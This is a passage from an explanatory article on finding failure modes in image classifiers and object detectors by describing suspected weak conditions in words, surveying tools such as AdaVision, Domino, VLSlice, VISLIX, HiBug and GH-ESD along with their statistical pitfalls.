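# Using natural language to search for failure modes in systems that do not use language

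## What it means to search a wordless system with words

An auditor can look for weaknesses in a machine-learning system by describing a suspected failure condition in ordinary words and having software find or create cases that fit the description. The system need not use language, because the auditor uses the words only to choose test cases. For example, an image classifier takes in pixels and outputs a category, an object detector draws labelled boxes around objects in a photograph, and a robot controller turns sensor readings into movements.

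Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, asked volunteers to find weaknesses in Google's Cloud Vision object detector. The researchers had picked it as a system whose failures would not be easy to find. Its average precision on stop signs and bicycles was between 0.7 and 0.8 (a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right). The volunteers typed descriptions, looked at the photographs that came back, and discovered that the detector misses stop signs partly covered by snow.

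In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) imagine an engineer at a car company who suspects that snow is a problem for the company's detector. The engineer has dash-cam photographs labelled "stop sign", but none are labelled for snow, so the engineer cannot filter for it. Checking every stop sign by hand would be slow, and the engineer would have to start again for the next suspicion.

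### Slices and gaps

The detector in this example is the *system under test*: the classifier, detector or controller that the auditor examines, and which takes no language as input during the test. The words "stop sign partly covered by snow" are the *description*. A *slice* is the set of all cases in a dataset, or in the world, that truly fit a description, whether or not any software recognises that they fit. An *error slice* is a slice on which the system under test fails clearly more often than it does overall. The *performance gap* is accuracy on all cases minus accuracy on the slice. With invented counts for 1,000 photographs of stop signs:

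| Cases | Number | Signs found | Accuracy | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 1,000 | 930 | 93% | |
| Sign partly covered by snow | 40 | 18 | 45% | 48 points |
| Sign free of snow | 960 | 912 | 95% | −2 points |
| Photograph taken at dusk | 200 | 184 | 92% | 1 point |

Dusk is a slice but hardly an error slice, whereas snow clearly is one. Snow lowers the detector's overall accuracy by only two points, because 40 bad cases are averaged with 960 good ones.

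Researchers choose how large a gap counts as "clearly more often". Johnson and colleagues set a threshold and give 0.2, or 20 percentage points, as an example. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) compare the slice with the rest of the data instead of the whole, and require a difference of ten points. Comparing with the rest changes little for snow (50 points instead of 48), but it matters for big slices, because the gap against the whole equals the gap against the rest multiplied by the share of cases outside the slice. If a slice holds 80% of the data and trails the rest by 20 points, it trails the whole by only 4.

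Real classifiers can have gaps as wide as the invented one, at least when researchers build them in. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues trained a necktie classifier on celebrity photographs selected so that neckties and eyeglasses mostly appeared together. Among people without a tie, the classifier was right 99.1% of the time overall but 51.9% of the time when the person wore glasses.

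A slice needs a shared, nameable trait, because otherwise the search is trivial. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can collect all the cases a system got wrong and obtain a group with a very high error rate. We learn nothing from that group except which cases the system got wrong.

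### The four steps of a search

One step is to propose a description, which may come from an engineer's hunch, a safety document, or a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text that answers in text). In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a language model a short account of the task and get back candidate conditions. For bicycle detection, these include "bicycle lying on the ground" and "bicycle at night". This step fails when nobody proposes the condition that matters or when the proposed description makes no sense. Gao and colleagues checked captions that two automatic methods had produced for groups of errors, and judged 61.6% of one method's captions and 33.3% of the other's to be nonsensical or about the wrong object. One of these captions was "a photo of skiing at sandal".

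A *matcher* is the model or program that decides which cases fit the description. Many matchers rely on embeddings. An embedding is a vector, a fixed-size list of numbers, that represents a piece of data. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as placing data with similar meanings close together. In a *joint embedding*, images and texts share one space, so a program can compute how close a photograph is to a sentence. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

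Suppose the space had only two dimensions, the first tracking how much stop sign there is and the second how much snow. The description "stop sign partly covered by snow" might sit at (3, 4), a photograph of a snow-covered sign at (4, 3), a sign in July at (5, 0) and an empty snowfield at (0, 5). Every one of these vectors has length 5, so each similarity is a sum of products divided by 25:

- covered sign: (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 0.96
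- empty snowfield: (3×0 + 4×5) / 25 = 0.80
- sign in July: (3×5 + 4×0) / 25 = 0.60

Sorting by similarity correctly ranks the covered sign first. But a clean sign on a snowy street would also be near (4, 3), because neither axis measures whether the snow is on the sign or beside it.

Real joint embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and nobody assigns them meanings. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced the best-known model of this kind, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for texts. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and adjusts both networks to raise the cosine similarity of the N true pairings and lower that of the N² − N false ones. The batch size was 32,768, which gives about a billion false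 pairings per step.

The trouble with the snowy street survives the extra dimensions. Gao and colleagues report that retrieval with CLIP gets worse as descriptions grow more complex, particularly when they contain several relations whose meaning changes if the two things swap places. Newer models do better without closing the matter. Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model with 3,072 dimensions, processes images and text together in one network where CLIP keeps them apart. Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, report that it ranks the right photograph first for 62.9% of captions on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and for 93.4% on a collection with long, detailed captions. (The COCO figure probably understates the model a little, since a short caption can fit several photographs equally well.)

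A matcher can also be a *vision-language model* (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. Zhang and colleagues show such a model an object in a photograph, ask whether a condition holds, and read the raw scores it gives to the words "yes" and "no" before it answers. Dividing e^yes by e^yes + e^no turns the two scores into a number between 0 and 1, so scores of 2 and 0 give 0.88. The model can still answer "yes" about something that is not in the picture.

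Wrong matches distort the result even if the description is perfect. Suppose the matcher returns 40 photographs for the snow description, but only 20 show covered signs and the other 20 show clean signs in snowy streets. If the detector finds 9 of the first group and 19 of the second, its accuracy on the selection is 70%, and a gap of 48 points has shrunk to 23. Wrong matches are probably also more common in conditions that are hard for detectors. Gannamaneni and colleagues describe earlier tests in which CLIP identified people's attributes well in portraits but less well in street scenes, where poor light and partly hidden pedestrians also make detection harder.

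To measure the error, the auditor runs the system under test on the selected cases and compares its outputs with the right answers. Someone has to know those answers, and dataset labels can be wrong. When Eyuboglu and colleagues examined 155 images on which a standard classifier had made mistakes about cars, they found several that showed cars but were labelled as something else. The number of failures also depends on what counts as an error. In Gao and colleagues' study, the detector passed if it boxed at least one of the stop signs in a photograph, and a stricter rule would have produced more failures from the same pictures.

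A measured performance gap may be due to chance. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) calculate in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* that if each test has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless slice, eight tests have a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of flagging at least one. A search that tries hundreds of descriptions will almost certainly flag some harmless slices. The researchers therefore make the statistical test stricter as the number of tests grows, and also require a gap large enough to matter. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), a paper on auditing language models, adds that a description suggested by a set of errors needs validation separate from the proposal. The same requirement applies to images.

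A description can also fit the failures without naming their cause. One automatic caption in Gao and colleagues' comparison, "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", made sense and described a group of images selected for errors, but the classifier failed on only 10% of new images that matched it. Zhang and colleagues try to screen out such cases by checking whether errors become more frequent as images fit the description more closely.

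### How the search came about

The search for weak slices, groups of examples on which a model does badly, began with data whose features already had names. Chung and colleagues built Slice Finder to search tables, where a slice is defined by a rule on the columns, such as "Education = Doctorate". They tested it on a model that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model's average loss, a penalty that grows with wrong and overconfident predictions, was 0.35 over about 30,000 people and 0.56 for the 400 with doctorates. A program can test thousands of such rules on a table, but it cannot do the same with photographs because they have no columns recording features such as snow.

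A case from medicine made the missing columns look dangerous. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. They measured its AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. The AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 for patients without one. Untreated patients are the ones in danger, but 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, so the average mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called such averages "falsely reassuring" and named the phenomenon hidden stratification.

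The dataset did not record drains. A radiologist noticed the pattern while reviewing the model's mistakes, then labelled the test images by hand to confirm it. Later methods automated the search for groups of related mistakes. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2022), for example, searches for systematic errors in groups that have no explicit label. But these methods generally left users to look at the images and work out what they had in common, as Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* explains.

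Joint embeddings filled that gap in 2022. Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues' method, groups errors in a joint embedding and then finds the phrases nearest each group. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, used one model to caption misclassified images and another to generate new images from the captions, then tested whether the classifier failed on those too. Both methods start with errors and find words for them, whereas AdaVision, the tool that Gao and colleagues' volunteers used, searches for cases that match a description.

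The two directions can miss different failures. Starting with errors gives the auditor little to work with when a good system makes few of them on an ordinary test set. If that set has no snowy stop signs, grouping the system's mistakes won't reveal a problem with snow. Starting with words lets the auditor search a larger collection for snow directly, but only if someone thinks of it. Before image-text models were involved, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried having an expert list the important subgroups in advance, and they observed the same limit: such a list offers no protection against subgroups the expert leaves out.

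### What words offer and what they leave out

Part of the appeal is that an auditor who has a matcher can search for failures in snow today and glare tomorrow without paying anyone to label every photograph for either. Results in words also help people decide what to do next. In Johnson and colleagues' example, a company that learns its detector fails on stop signs in snow can collect more photographs in snowy regions or delay the release there. A cluster of unexplained errors wouldn't support either decision. Gannamaneni and colleagues add that safety engineers already write down the conditions in which a system is meant to work, its *operational design domain*, so they can use a weakness stated in the same terms directly in a safety argument. Because people act on these descriptions, a wrong one can do more harm. If the detector in fact works in snow, the company has misdirected its effort,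 and retraining on the new photographs may even make the detector worse elsewhere.

Language is an odd tool for searching a system that does not use it, though. The detector responds to patterns of pixels and was never built around a concept of snow. Those patterns may or may not match anything English has a term for. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) deals with failures that come from properties of the image signal, such as subtle differences in how a machine acquired the X-ray. Clinical records do not mention these properties, and a radiologist might have no phrase for them either. *CB-SLICE* (2026) raises the further objection that the model supplying the descriptions has no connection to the internal logic of the system under test, so its explanation may be inaccurate or biased.

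The evidence is mixed on whether the search should use the tested system's own internal representation. Stanford AI Lab reports a comparison on classifiers in which researchers had deliberately planted weaknesses. Searches in a joint embedding recovered the weak slices better than searches in the classifier's own activations, with the share of the top ten cases that belonged to the slice 15 percentage points higher. A classifier learns to discard information that does not help with its task, which may include the trait an auditor needs. But the planted slices came from existing labels such as "eyeglasses", so every failure in the comparison already had a name. The result is good evidence that joint embeddings help to find weaknesses people can name, but it does not show how many of a system's weaknesses people can name.

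## Typing a description and retrieving matching images

With AdaVision, the tool that Gao and colleagues gave their volunteers, a person describes a possible weakness and the tool retrieves matching photographs. The person marks the ones that the system under test got wrong, and the tool uses those marks to look for more failures of the same kind. Volunteers found close to twice as many failures this way as with plain text search. But because the search targets failures, it makes them look more common than they are, so an auditor needs a separate set of photographs to measure how often the system fails.

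### How AdaVision searches

The auditor types a description, called a *topic* in the tool, such as "stop sign partly covered by snow". CLIP turns the topic into a vector, and the tool retrieves images with nearby vectors from LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned images on the public web.

The search settings affect which images come back. The sample configuration in the code for *AdaVision* gives some weight to an "aesthetic" score, which favours attractive pictures, and turns on a filter against unsafe ones. The underlying search software also leaves out violent images by default, according to the *clip-retrieval* documentation on ecosyste.ms. An auditor looking for grainy night photographs or road accidents may therefore miss some that are on the web.

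The tool runs the system under test on each photograph and shows the output. The auditor labels the case as passed, failed or off-topic. For example, a clean sign on a snowy street is off-topic and counts neither for nor against the detector.

From the second round on, the tool builds its query from the description and three earlier labelled cases, which it draws at random with weights that favour failures. The weight of a case is 1 − y·s, where y is −1 for a failure and 1 for a pass, and s is the system's confidence in its output, from 0 to 1. Suppose the auditor has labelled a failure with s = 0.9, a failure with s = 0.4 and a pass with s = 0.8. Their weights are 1.9, 1.4 and 0.2, so each draw picks the first failure 54% of the time and the pass 6%. If the system doesn't report a confidence score, the tool sets s to 1, so passes get a weight of 0 and are never drawn.

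The tool mixes the three image vectors in random proportions to get a single vector, q_i. It then blends q_i with the text vector q_t by spherical interpolation:

slerp(q_t, q_i, r) = [sin((1 − r)θ) / sin θ] · q_t + [sin(rθ) / sin θ] · q_i

Here both vectors have length 1, θ is the angle between them, and r is a random number between 0 and 1. The new query lies a fraction r of the way along the arc from the text vector to the image vector. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the description pointed along (3, 4) and the photograph of a covered sign along (4, 3). Scaled to length 1, they become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), about 16° apart. At r = 0.5, both multipliers are 0.505 and the new query is (0.707, 0.707).

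Texts and images usually lie much further apart than that in CLIP's real space. In an example from the clip-retrieval documentation, a kitten photograph has a similarity of only 0.24 to the words "an image of a cat", an angle of 76°. Blending can therefore move the query far from the words, toward features that the failures share but the auditor never typed, such as a camera angle or a background. It can also move the query off topic, because the description has almost no influence when r is close to 1.

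Before showing a new batch, the tool drops near-copies of earlier cases (cosine similarity above 0.9) and sorts the rest with two small support vector classifiers, which learn a boundary between two groups of vectors. It retrains them each round in less than a second. Their input combines the CLIP vectors of the photograph and the system's output, so they can learn that "microwave" is usually a mistake when the topic is bananas on a kitchen counter. One classifier predicts passes and failures and puts the most likely failures first, while the other moves photographs that look off-topic to the end. The auditor confirms or corrects the predicted labels.

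AdaVision also suggests topics by prompting GPT-3, a language model, with requests such as "List some unexpected places to see a {LABEL}", with the object's name filled in. A second round of prompts includes the topics with the highest failure rates so far, so the tool steers the choice of both descriptions and photographs toward failures.

### The user study

Gao and colleagues recruited 40 participants for one-hour video sessions. Each participant did one timed round with AdaVision and one with plain text search, whose results did not adapt to the labels. The captioning model in the third task writes text but takes only an image as input.

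| Task | Participants | Minutes per round | Failures needed for a "bug" | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bananas or brooms | 16 | 20 | 10 | 0.59 |
| Detecting bicycles or stop signs | 16 | 15 | 8 | 0.88 |
| Captioning scenes in kitchens or elementary schools | 8 | 20 | 10 | 0.97 |

The effect size is the average difference between a participant's two failure counts, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. In captioning, AdaVision's average advantage was about as large as its standard deviation across participants. All three differences were statistically significant, though eight people is a small group.

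Participants had to switch topics after reaching the threshold, so nobody could inflate their total by staying with one productive topic. With AdaVision, 28 of the 40 participants found at least one bug, compared with 16 using plain search. That comparison probably matters more to an auditor than the failure count, because thirty similar failures may amount to one weakness. The study compared plain search with AdaVision as a whole, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the blended queries and how much from the sorting. Of the 34 participants who used the topic suggestions, 24 found them helpful.

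### Why steering distorts the failure rate

This study defines a bug by the number of failures, regardless of how many photographs fit the topic, so a bug need not be an error slice. In the invented example from the earlier table, the detector missed the sign in 16 of 200 dusk photographs. Suppose an auditor types "stop sign at dusk", marks the first few misses, and uses the tool to look for similar cases. After some rounds, the auditor has labelled 40 photographs and found 12 failures. The failure rate looks like 30%, but the true rate at dusk is 8%, barely above the detector's overall 7%. The 12 failures are real and may well share a cause, such as a low sun directly behind the sign, but "stop sign at dusk" is the wrong description of that cause.

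Statisticians can often correct for uneven sampling by giving more weight to cases that were less likely to be selected. To do this, they need to know each case's chance of selection, and every chance must be above zero. Neither condition holds here, because a photograph far from every query never comes up, and the chances of the others depend on which cases the auditor labeled earlier.

The remedy is for the auditor to settle on the wording, then draw new photographs that fit it without looking at the system's output, and count the failures among all of them. A random sample of 50 dusk photographs would contain about four failures. Four failures out of 50 gives a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 19% for the true rate, which is wide but excludes 30%.

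To measure failure rates, Gao and colleagues searched again using only the topic's name, excluded images that users had already seen, and took the first 50 that fit. This removes the bias toward known failures, but the first 50 are the images CLIP ranks closest to the words, so they may be plainer or more typical than the topic's other images. The failure rate could be higher or lower further down the ranking.

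### Repairing the weaknesses

If a topic describes a real weakness, training the system on a few photographs that match the topic should improve its performance on other matching photographs. Gao and colleagues tested this with 30 topics, five for each of six objects, including "witch flying on a broom" and "candle by window in snowstorm". One of the researchers had found the topics for candles and wine bottles, so a third of the topics came from someone who knew the tool well.

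The classifier was right on 72.6% of the topic images, compared with 87.7% of the images of the same six objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The difference is substantial, though part of it may come from comparing two collections. Even on topics that people had picked out as bugs, the classifier got nearly three quarters of the images right.

The researchers then trained it further on 20 images per topic, and separately on a comparison set chosen without the tool. They removed near-duplicates between the training and test images. The accuracies, in percent, were:

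| Test images | Before | After training on the topics | After training on the comparison set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 discovered topics | 72.6 | 91.2 | 82.5 |
| 19 control topics | 91.3 | 91.2 | 90.8 |
| 12 other weak topics for the same objects | 61.0 | 74.7 | 65.6 |
| ImageNet, all objects | 88.4 | 88.4 | 88.5 |

The control topics test whether the repair merely taught the classifier a new shortcut. A classifier that learned to label every kitchen counter "banana" would do well on "banana on kitchen countertop" but badly on photographs of kitchens without bananas. The control topics, such as a microwave in a kitchen or a person holding a mop, therefore resemble the discovered topics but have different correct labels. Accuracy on them hardly changed.

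The comparison set produced 9.9 of the 18.6 points gained on the discovered topics, so about half of the improvement did not require finding the weaknesses first. Accuracy also rose on weak topics outside the training set, such as "lace sandal", which suggests that the classifier learned more than the 30 conditions it was trained on.

### Counterexamples and written explanations

A search that follows failures tends to cover only one part of a slice. *VLSlice*, by Slyman, Kahng and Lee, addresses this by showing the user counterexamples. The tool audits CLIP, which takes text as input, but an auditor could use the same safeguard on a detector.

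The user types two captions, such as "A photo of a person" and "A photo of a CEO". The tool takes the images closest to the first caption (3,000 in the study), ranks them by similarity to each caption, and subtracts the first percentile rank from the second. A photograph at the 60th percentile for "person" and the 90th for "CEO" scores +0.30, so CLIP links it with CEOs more strongly than its similarity to "person" would suggest. The tool groups images that look alike and have similar scores. Once the user has collected some images, it can suggest counterexamples, which are groups that look similar but have scores of the opposite sign. In one example, a user's images of people with glasses had positive scores and showed mostly masculine-looking people. The counterexamples showed feminine-looking people with glasses and had negative scores, so glasses alone did not explain the link.

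In a study with 22 participants, VLSlice users collected about 85 more images per task than users of a plain ranked list, and their sets were more coherent. They also found slightly more slices and missed slightly fewer relevant images, but both differences could be due to chance. The plain list left its users overconfident. They rated the coherence of their own sets at 5.1 out of 7, but many had named sets "formal wear" that contained only masculine-looking people in suits. For the stop-sign detector, the equivalent counterexamples would be snow-covered signs that it does find. If there are many, the description probably needs narrowing.

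*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) matches a typed query to written explanations of a detector's mistakes rather than directly to images. A VLM and a language model write an explanation for every mistake the detector made on a labelled test set, covering details such as the weather, the lighting and anything blocking the view. The tool then retrieves the mistakes whose explanations are closest in meaning to the query. An engineer can therefore search for a suspected cause, as one did with "errors caused by buses". The results depend on how accurate the explanations are. For example, the tool attributed one group of a dog detector's mistakes to confusion with towels and pillows, when the detector had more likely boxed only part of the dog.

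One of the six driver-assistance experts who tried the tool typed "Car in the snow weather" and adjusted the similarity cut-off. The resulting selection contained 5 false alarms and 8 missed cars. *VISLIX* reports a detector precision (the share of its boxes that are right) of 0.38 and a recall (the share of cars it finds) of 0.27 for this slice, compared with 0.80 and 0.78 across the whole test set.

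The snow figures imply only three correct detections, and these were not selected by the query. The query searches only the explanations of mistakes, and the tool then adds correct detections whose image vectors lie close to one of those mistakes. If the test set held 30 more snowy cars that the detector found, but whose image vectors lay further away, recall in snow would be 33 out of 41, or 80%, about the same as everywhere else. Although this search involved no repeated steering, it started from failures, so the 13 mistakes show that the detector can fail in snow but not how often it does.

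Yan and colleagues also tried to repair a person detector that had eight weak slices. Further training on images that CLIP matched to written descriptions of those slices raised the detector's mean average precision from 0.754 to 0.785. Training on images chosen for their visual similarity to the slices raised it to 0.788, so words were about as good as pictures for finding useful training images. The researchers measured both gains on the images in which the experts had found the weaknesses, so the gains on new photographs may be smaller.

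### Newer models and the withdrawn image collection

AdaVision's code accepts the image search as a setting, so an auditor could replace CLIP with a newer joint embedding, such as Gemini Embedding 2. The auditor would then have to compute a new vector for every image in the collection, because vectors from different models are not comparable. LAION's *CLIP-RETRIEVAL UPDATE* (2023) announced a second search index for LAION-5B when the organisation moved to another version of CLIP.

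Newer methods can also work without an auditor inspecting the results of each round. Zhang and colleagues use a VLM and a statistical check instead. They also released a set of expert-defined error slices from detection and segmentation (outlining objects pixel by pixel) that other researchers can use to test their own search methods.

The collection that AdaVision searched is no longer available in its original form. LAION (2023) withdrew it in December 2023, after a researcher at Stanford found links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion links. Researchers have to request access, and LAION strongly advises against industrial use. LAION does not mention a replacement for the hosted search index in the announcement.

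The new version contains nothing collected after September 2022. It consists of links, so it also shrinks as websites remove pictures. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that a large portion of the images have become unavailable. An auditor who typed one of the volunteers' topics today would get different photographs and might reach a different conclusion about the same detector.

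Auditors can instead build an index of their own pictures. According to the documentation on ecosyste.ms, computing vectors for 10 million images takes about two hours on a single consumer graphics card. A car company could therefore index a large dash-cam archive in an afternoon, and the pictures would come from the cameras its detector uses. But even a large archive is far smaller than the web, and it may contain only a few snow-covered stop signs.

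## Letting error clusters and language models propose the descriptions

A person using AdaVision still decides what to type. Software can do this instead by grouping the system's errors and describing each group, or by having a language model list conditions that might cause errors and checking them against the data. Grouping did badly when Gao and colleagues compared it with people's topics. Language models have done better since, though their strongest result comes from a benchmark that suits them.

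### Domino: group the images, then name the groups

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, first turns every image into a vector in a joint embedding. It then sorts the images into groups with a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several overlapping populations. An ordinary mixture model would group images by appearance alone. Domino's also uses the correct labels and the tested system's predictions, so images with the same kind of mistake tend to end up together. It looks for the groups that maximise

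Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here zᵢ is the vector of image i, yᵢ is its correct label, ŷᵢ is the system's prediction and Sⱼ is group j. The number γ sets how much labels and predictions count compared with appearance. Suppose the system misses a stop sign in a photograph that looks twice as typical of group A as of group B. Such misses occur in 5% of group A and 50% of group B. If the groups are otherwise alike, the odds are 2 to 1 for A when γ = 0. When γ = 1, the comparison is 2 × 0.05 against 0.5, so the odds are 5 to 1 for B.

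Choosing γ is hard. Gao and colleagues began with Domino's usual value of 10 and got groups that contained no errors. They settled on 40 because larger values produced groups of images with too little in common.

Domino names a group by averaging the group's vectors, subtracting the average vector of the group's most common class, and picking the phrase whose vector has the largest dot product (the sum of the products of corresponding entries) with the result. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where the axes track stop signs and snow, suppose a group averages (4, 3) and all stop-sign images average (4.8, 0.5). The phrase "stop sign" is at (5, 0) and "snow" is at (0, 5). Without the subtraction, Domino would pick "stop sign", with a dot product of 20 against 15 for "snow", and the auditor would learn nothing new. The subtraction leaves (−0.8, 2.5), so Domino picks "snow", with a dot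 product of 12.5 against −4 for "stop sign".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a model, a known weak slice and a dataset of ordinary photographs, chest X-rays or recordings of brain activity. They created the weaknesses by making a subtype rare in the training data, making the correct label correlate with an irrelevant feature, or corrupting some of a subtype's labels. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On the photographs, the phrase it ranked first was the slice's name or a synonym for 35% of rare slices, 41% of correlation slices and 39% of slices with corrupted labels.

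The 36% figure may slightly understate performance, because a trained model can have real weaknesses besides the known one, and a method gets no credit for finding those. The researchers therefore also simulated models whose other errors were random.

It is less clear how much the joint embedding and the mixture model contributed. With classifiers actually trained on photographs, Domino did no better with CLIP than with BiT, a model that learned from images without text. CLIP had a nine-point advantage only with the simulated models. So language clearly helped name the groups but may not have helped find them.

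For correlation slices, simply grouping the images by their combination of correct label and prediction beat the mixture model. This makes sense for classifiers like the necktie one. If that classifier treats glasses as a sign of a tie, most people it wrongly labels as wearing a tie will have glasses on, so that group needs no further clustering.

### Domino's captions against people's topics

If a description names a real weakness, new images that fit it should also cause failures. Gao and colleagues used this to compare Domino with topics that people had found in AdaVision. They used the 30 topics from the repair experiment and had two versions of Domino produce five captions each for the same six objects, then measured failure rates on 50 web images per description, as before. One version of Domino filled in phrase templates with a language model, and the other used captions from an image-captioning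 model. The average failure rates, in percent, were:

| Source of descriptions | ViT-H/14 (large, recent classifier) | ResNet-50 (older, smaller classifier) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain search for "a photo of" the object | 1.3 | 15.7 |
| Domino with phrase templates | 8.6 | 20.4 |
| Domino with a captioning model | 7.3 | 25.5 |
| People using AdaVision | 28.5 | 56.9 |

These averages overstate how well Domino does, because they leave out its many nonsensical captions. They also leave out a few grammatical captions for which the researchers could find no images, including "a photo of munitions and broom".

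Gao and colleagues describe Domino's failure rates as close to the baselines, and those rates are below ViT-H/14's 11.5% error rate on ImageNet. But on ImageNet, only one answer is correct even when a picture shows several objects, so more answers count as wrong. Domino's captions led to five or six times as many ViT-H/14 failures as a plain search of the same web collection, so they did point to harder images, though not to very hard ones.

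The AdaVision users had some advantages. For each object, the researchers took the five topics with the most failures in the AdaVision session. The test images were new, so known failures did not inflate the rates directly, but the comparison was still between a session's best topics and whatever Domino returned. The users had also searched the same web collection that supplied the test images.

Domino, by contrast, used only ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 images per object. An error rate of 11.5% means about six mistakes per object, and Domino split the 50 images into 25 groups before choosing five. Groups that small can easily reflect chance. The comparison is good evidence against clustering a strong classifier's few mistakes on a small test set, but weaker evidence about how well clustering could work with thousands of mistakes.

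People had found their topics by testing only ViT-H/14, but the same topics made ResNet-50 fail more than half the time. Different classifiers therefore share at least some weaknesses, so a language model can propose conditions that are hard in general without having seen the system being tested.

### Tagging every image

*HiBug*, by Chen, Li and Xu, describes the images before looking for errors. For a classifier that detects lipstick, they asked ChatGPT for attributes that describe human appearance, such as gender, age and hair colour. A vision-language model then collected the possible values of each attribute from a sample of images and gave every image one value per attribute. HiBug groups images with the same values and looks for groups where the classifier has low accuracy. The shared values serve as each group's description. In the lipstick example, HiBug can reveal that the classifier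 relies on gender because its training images showed lipstick mostly on women.

On correlation problems from Domino's benchmark, HiBug named the feature behind the classifier's predictions in 72.6% of 457 cases, whereas Domino named its correlation slices 41% of the time. The figures are not directly comparable because Chen and colleagues tested HiBug only on correlations of at least 0.7, while Domino's average includes much weaker ones.

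Poor tags make the groups unreliable. In one set of HiBug's tags, the values for age included "young", "teens" and "12", so the same child could have been put in any of three groups. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) made the values more consistent and added attributes of the background and of the whole picture, such as clutter and sharpness. They also showed GPT-4 pairs of images and asked it for attributes that distinguish them.

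Adding attributes makes the search harder because a failure may depend on several conditions at once. With n attributes of m values each, there are C(n, i) · mⁱ ways to combine i of them, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attributes from n. Ten attributes with four values each give 40 single tags, 720 pairs and 7,680 triples. Across all sizes, there are about 9.8 million combinations.

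HiBug2 avoids most of the work of checking every combination of tags by discarding any with fewer than ten images. Adding a tag cannot add images to a group, so the program can also skip every longer combination that contains a discarded one. It could not skip combinations this way based on accuracy, which can rise or fall when a group shrinks. For combinations of four attributes, the search ran about 510 times faster than checking every one.

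The drawback is that HiBug2 leaves out rare combinations of conditions. In the invented stop-sign data, 40 of 1,000 photographs show covered signs and a fifth were taken at dusk. If the two conditions are unrelated, only eight photographs show a covered sign at dusk, and HiBug2 would never report on them.

Even so, the lists are long. Using combinations of three attributes and a threshold of 20 percentage points, HiBug2 reported 1,086 error slices for a small classifier of five kinds of bear, and between 2,014 and 4,808 for each of four detectors of cars and pedestrians. These slices are not all separate faults. When Chen and colleagues trained the bear classifier further on 20 images of white, sitting teddy bears, accuracy on that slice rose from 50% to 87.5%. Accuracy also rose slightly on error slices that shared one of its tags, from 84.0% to 86.2%, but fell on unrelated error slices,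 from 82.9% to 79.1%.

Some entries may not be faults. A classifier that is right 78% of the time will, by chance, get five or fewer images right in about 5% of ten-image slices that are no harder than the rest. A score that low passes the threshold, so checking 1,000 such slices would produce about 50 false alarms. Chen and colleagues argue that an occasional wrong tag rarely changes a slice's average. That is reasonable for a slice of several hundred images, but in a slice of ten, two wrong tags can move the accuracy by 20 points.

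Chen and colleagues also had GPT propose weak combinations for each task without information about the system under test. Performance on these was 18.4% below the overall level for the bear classifier, 27.2% below for a model that locates people's joints, and 18.0% below for a car and pedestrian detector. So general knowledge predicts weaknesses. One reason may be that detectors tend to fail on the same slices. The worst tenth of slices overlapped by 86% on average across the four detectors, but by only 31% for three bear classifiers.

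Tags remain a clumsy way to describe relations. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" fit both a bicycle behind a person and a person behind a bicycle. *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, by Collevati, Eiter and Higuera, instead turns each picture into a scene graph, a list of its objects with their attributes and relations. The method then learns logical rules that hold for misclassified pictures but not for the others. These rules correctly described weaknesses that the researchers had planted, such as a type of bicycle that was rare in training and looked like a common one. The rules can only use what the scene graph contains, so someone still has to choose the vocabulary.

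### GH-ESD: propose a phrase, then check the trend

Zhang and colleagues at Apple keep each condition as a phrase in ordinary English, which can express relations directly. Their method, GH-ESD, gets its descriptions from two sources.

The first is general knowledge. As in the earlier bicycle example, a language model lists candidate conditions from a short account of the task. The request covers the object, the background, the image quality, the camera and the surroundings. For a detector, the request separates objects it might miss, things it might mistake for the object, and objects it might misclassify. The language model is given no images at this stage.

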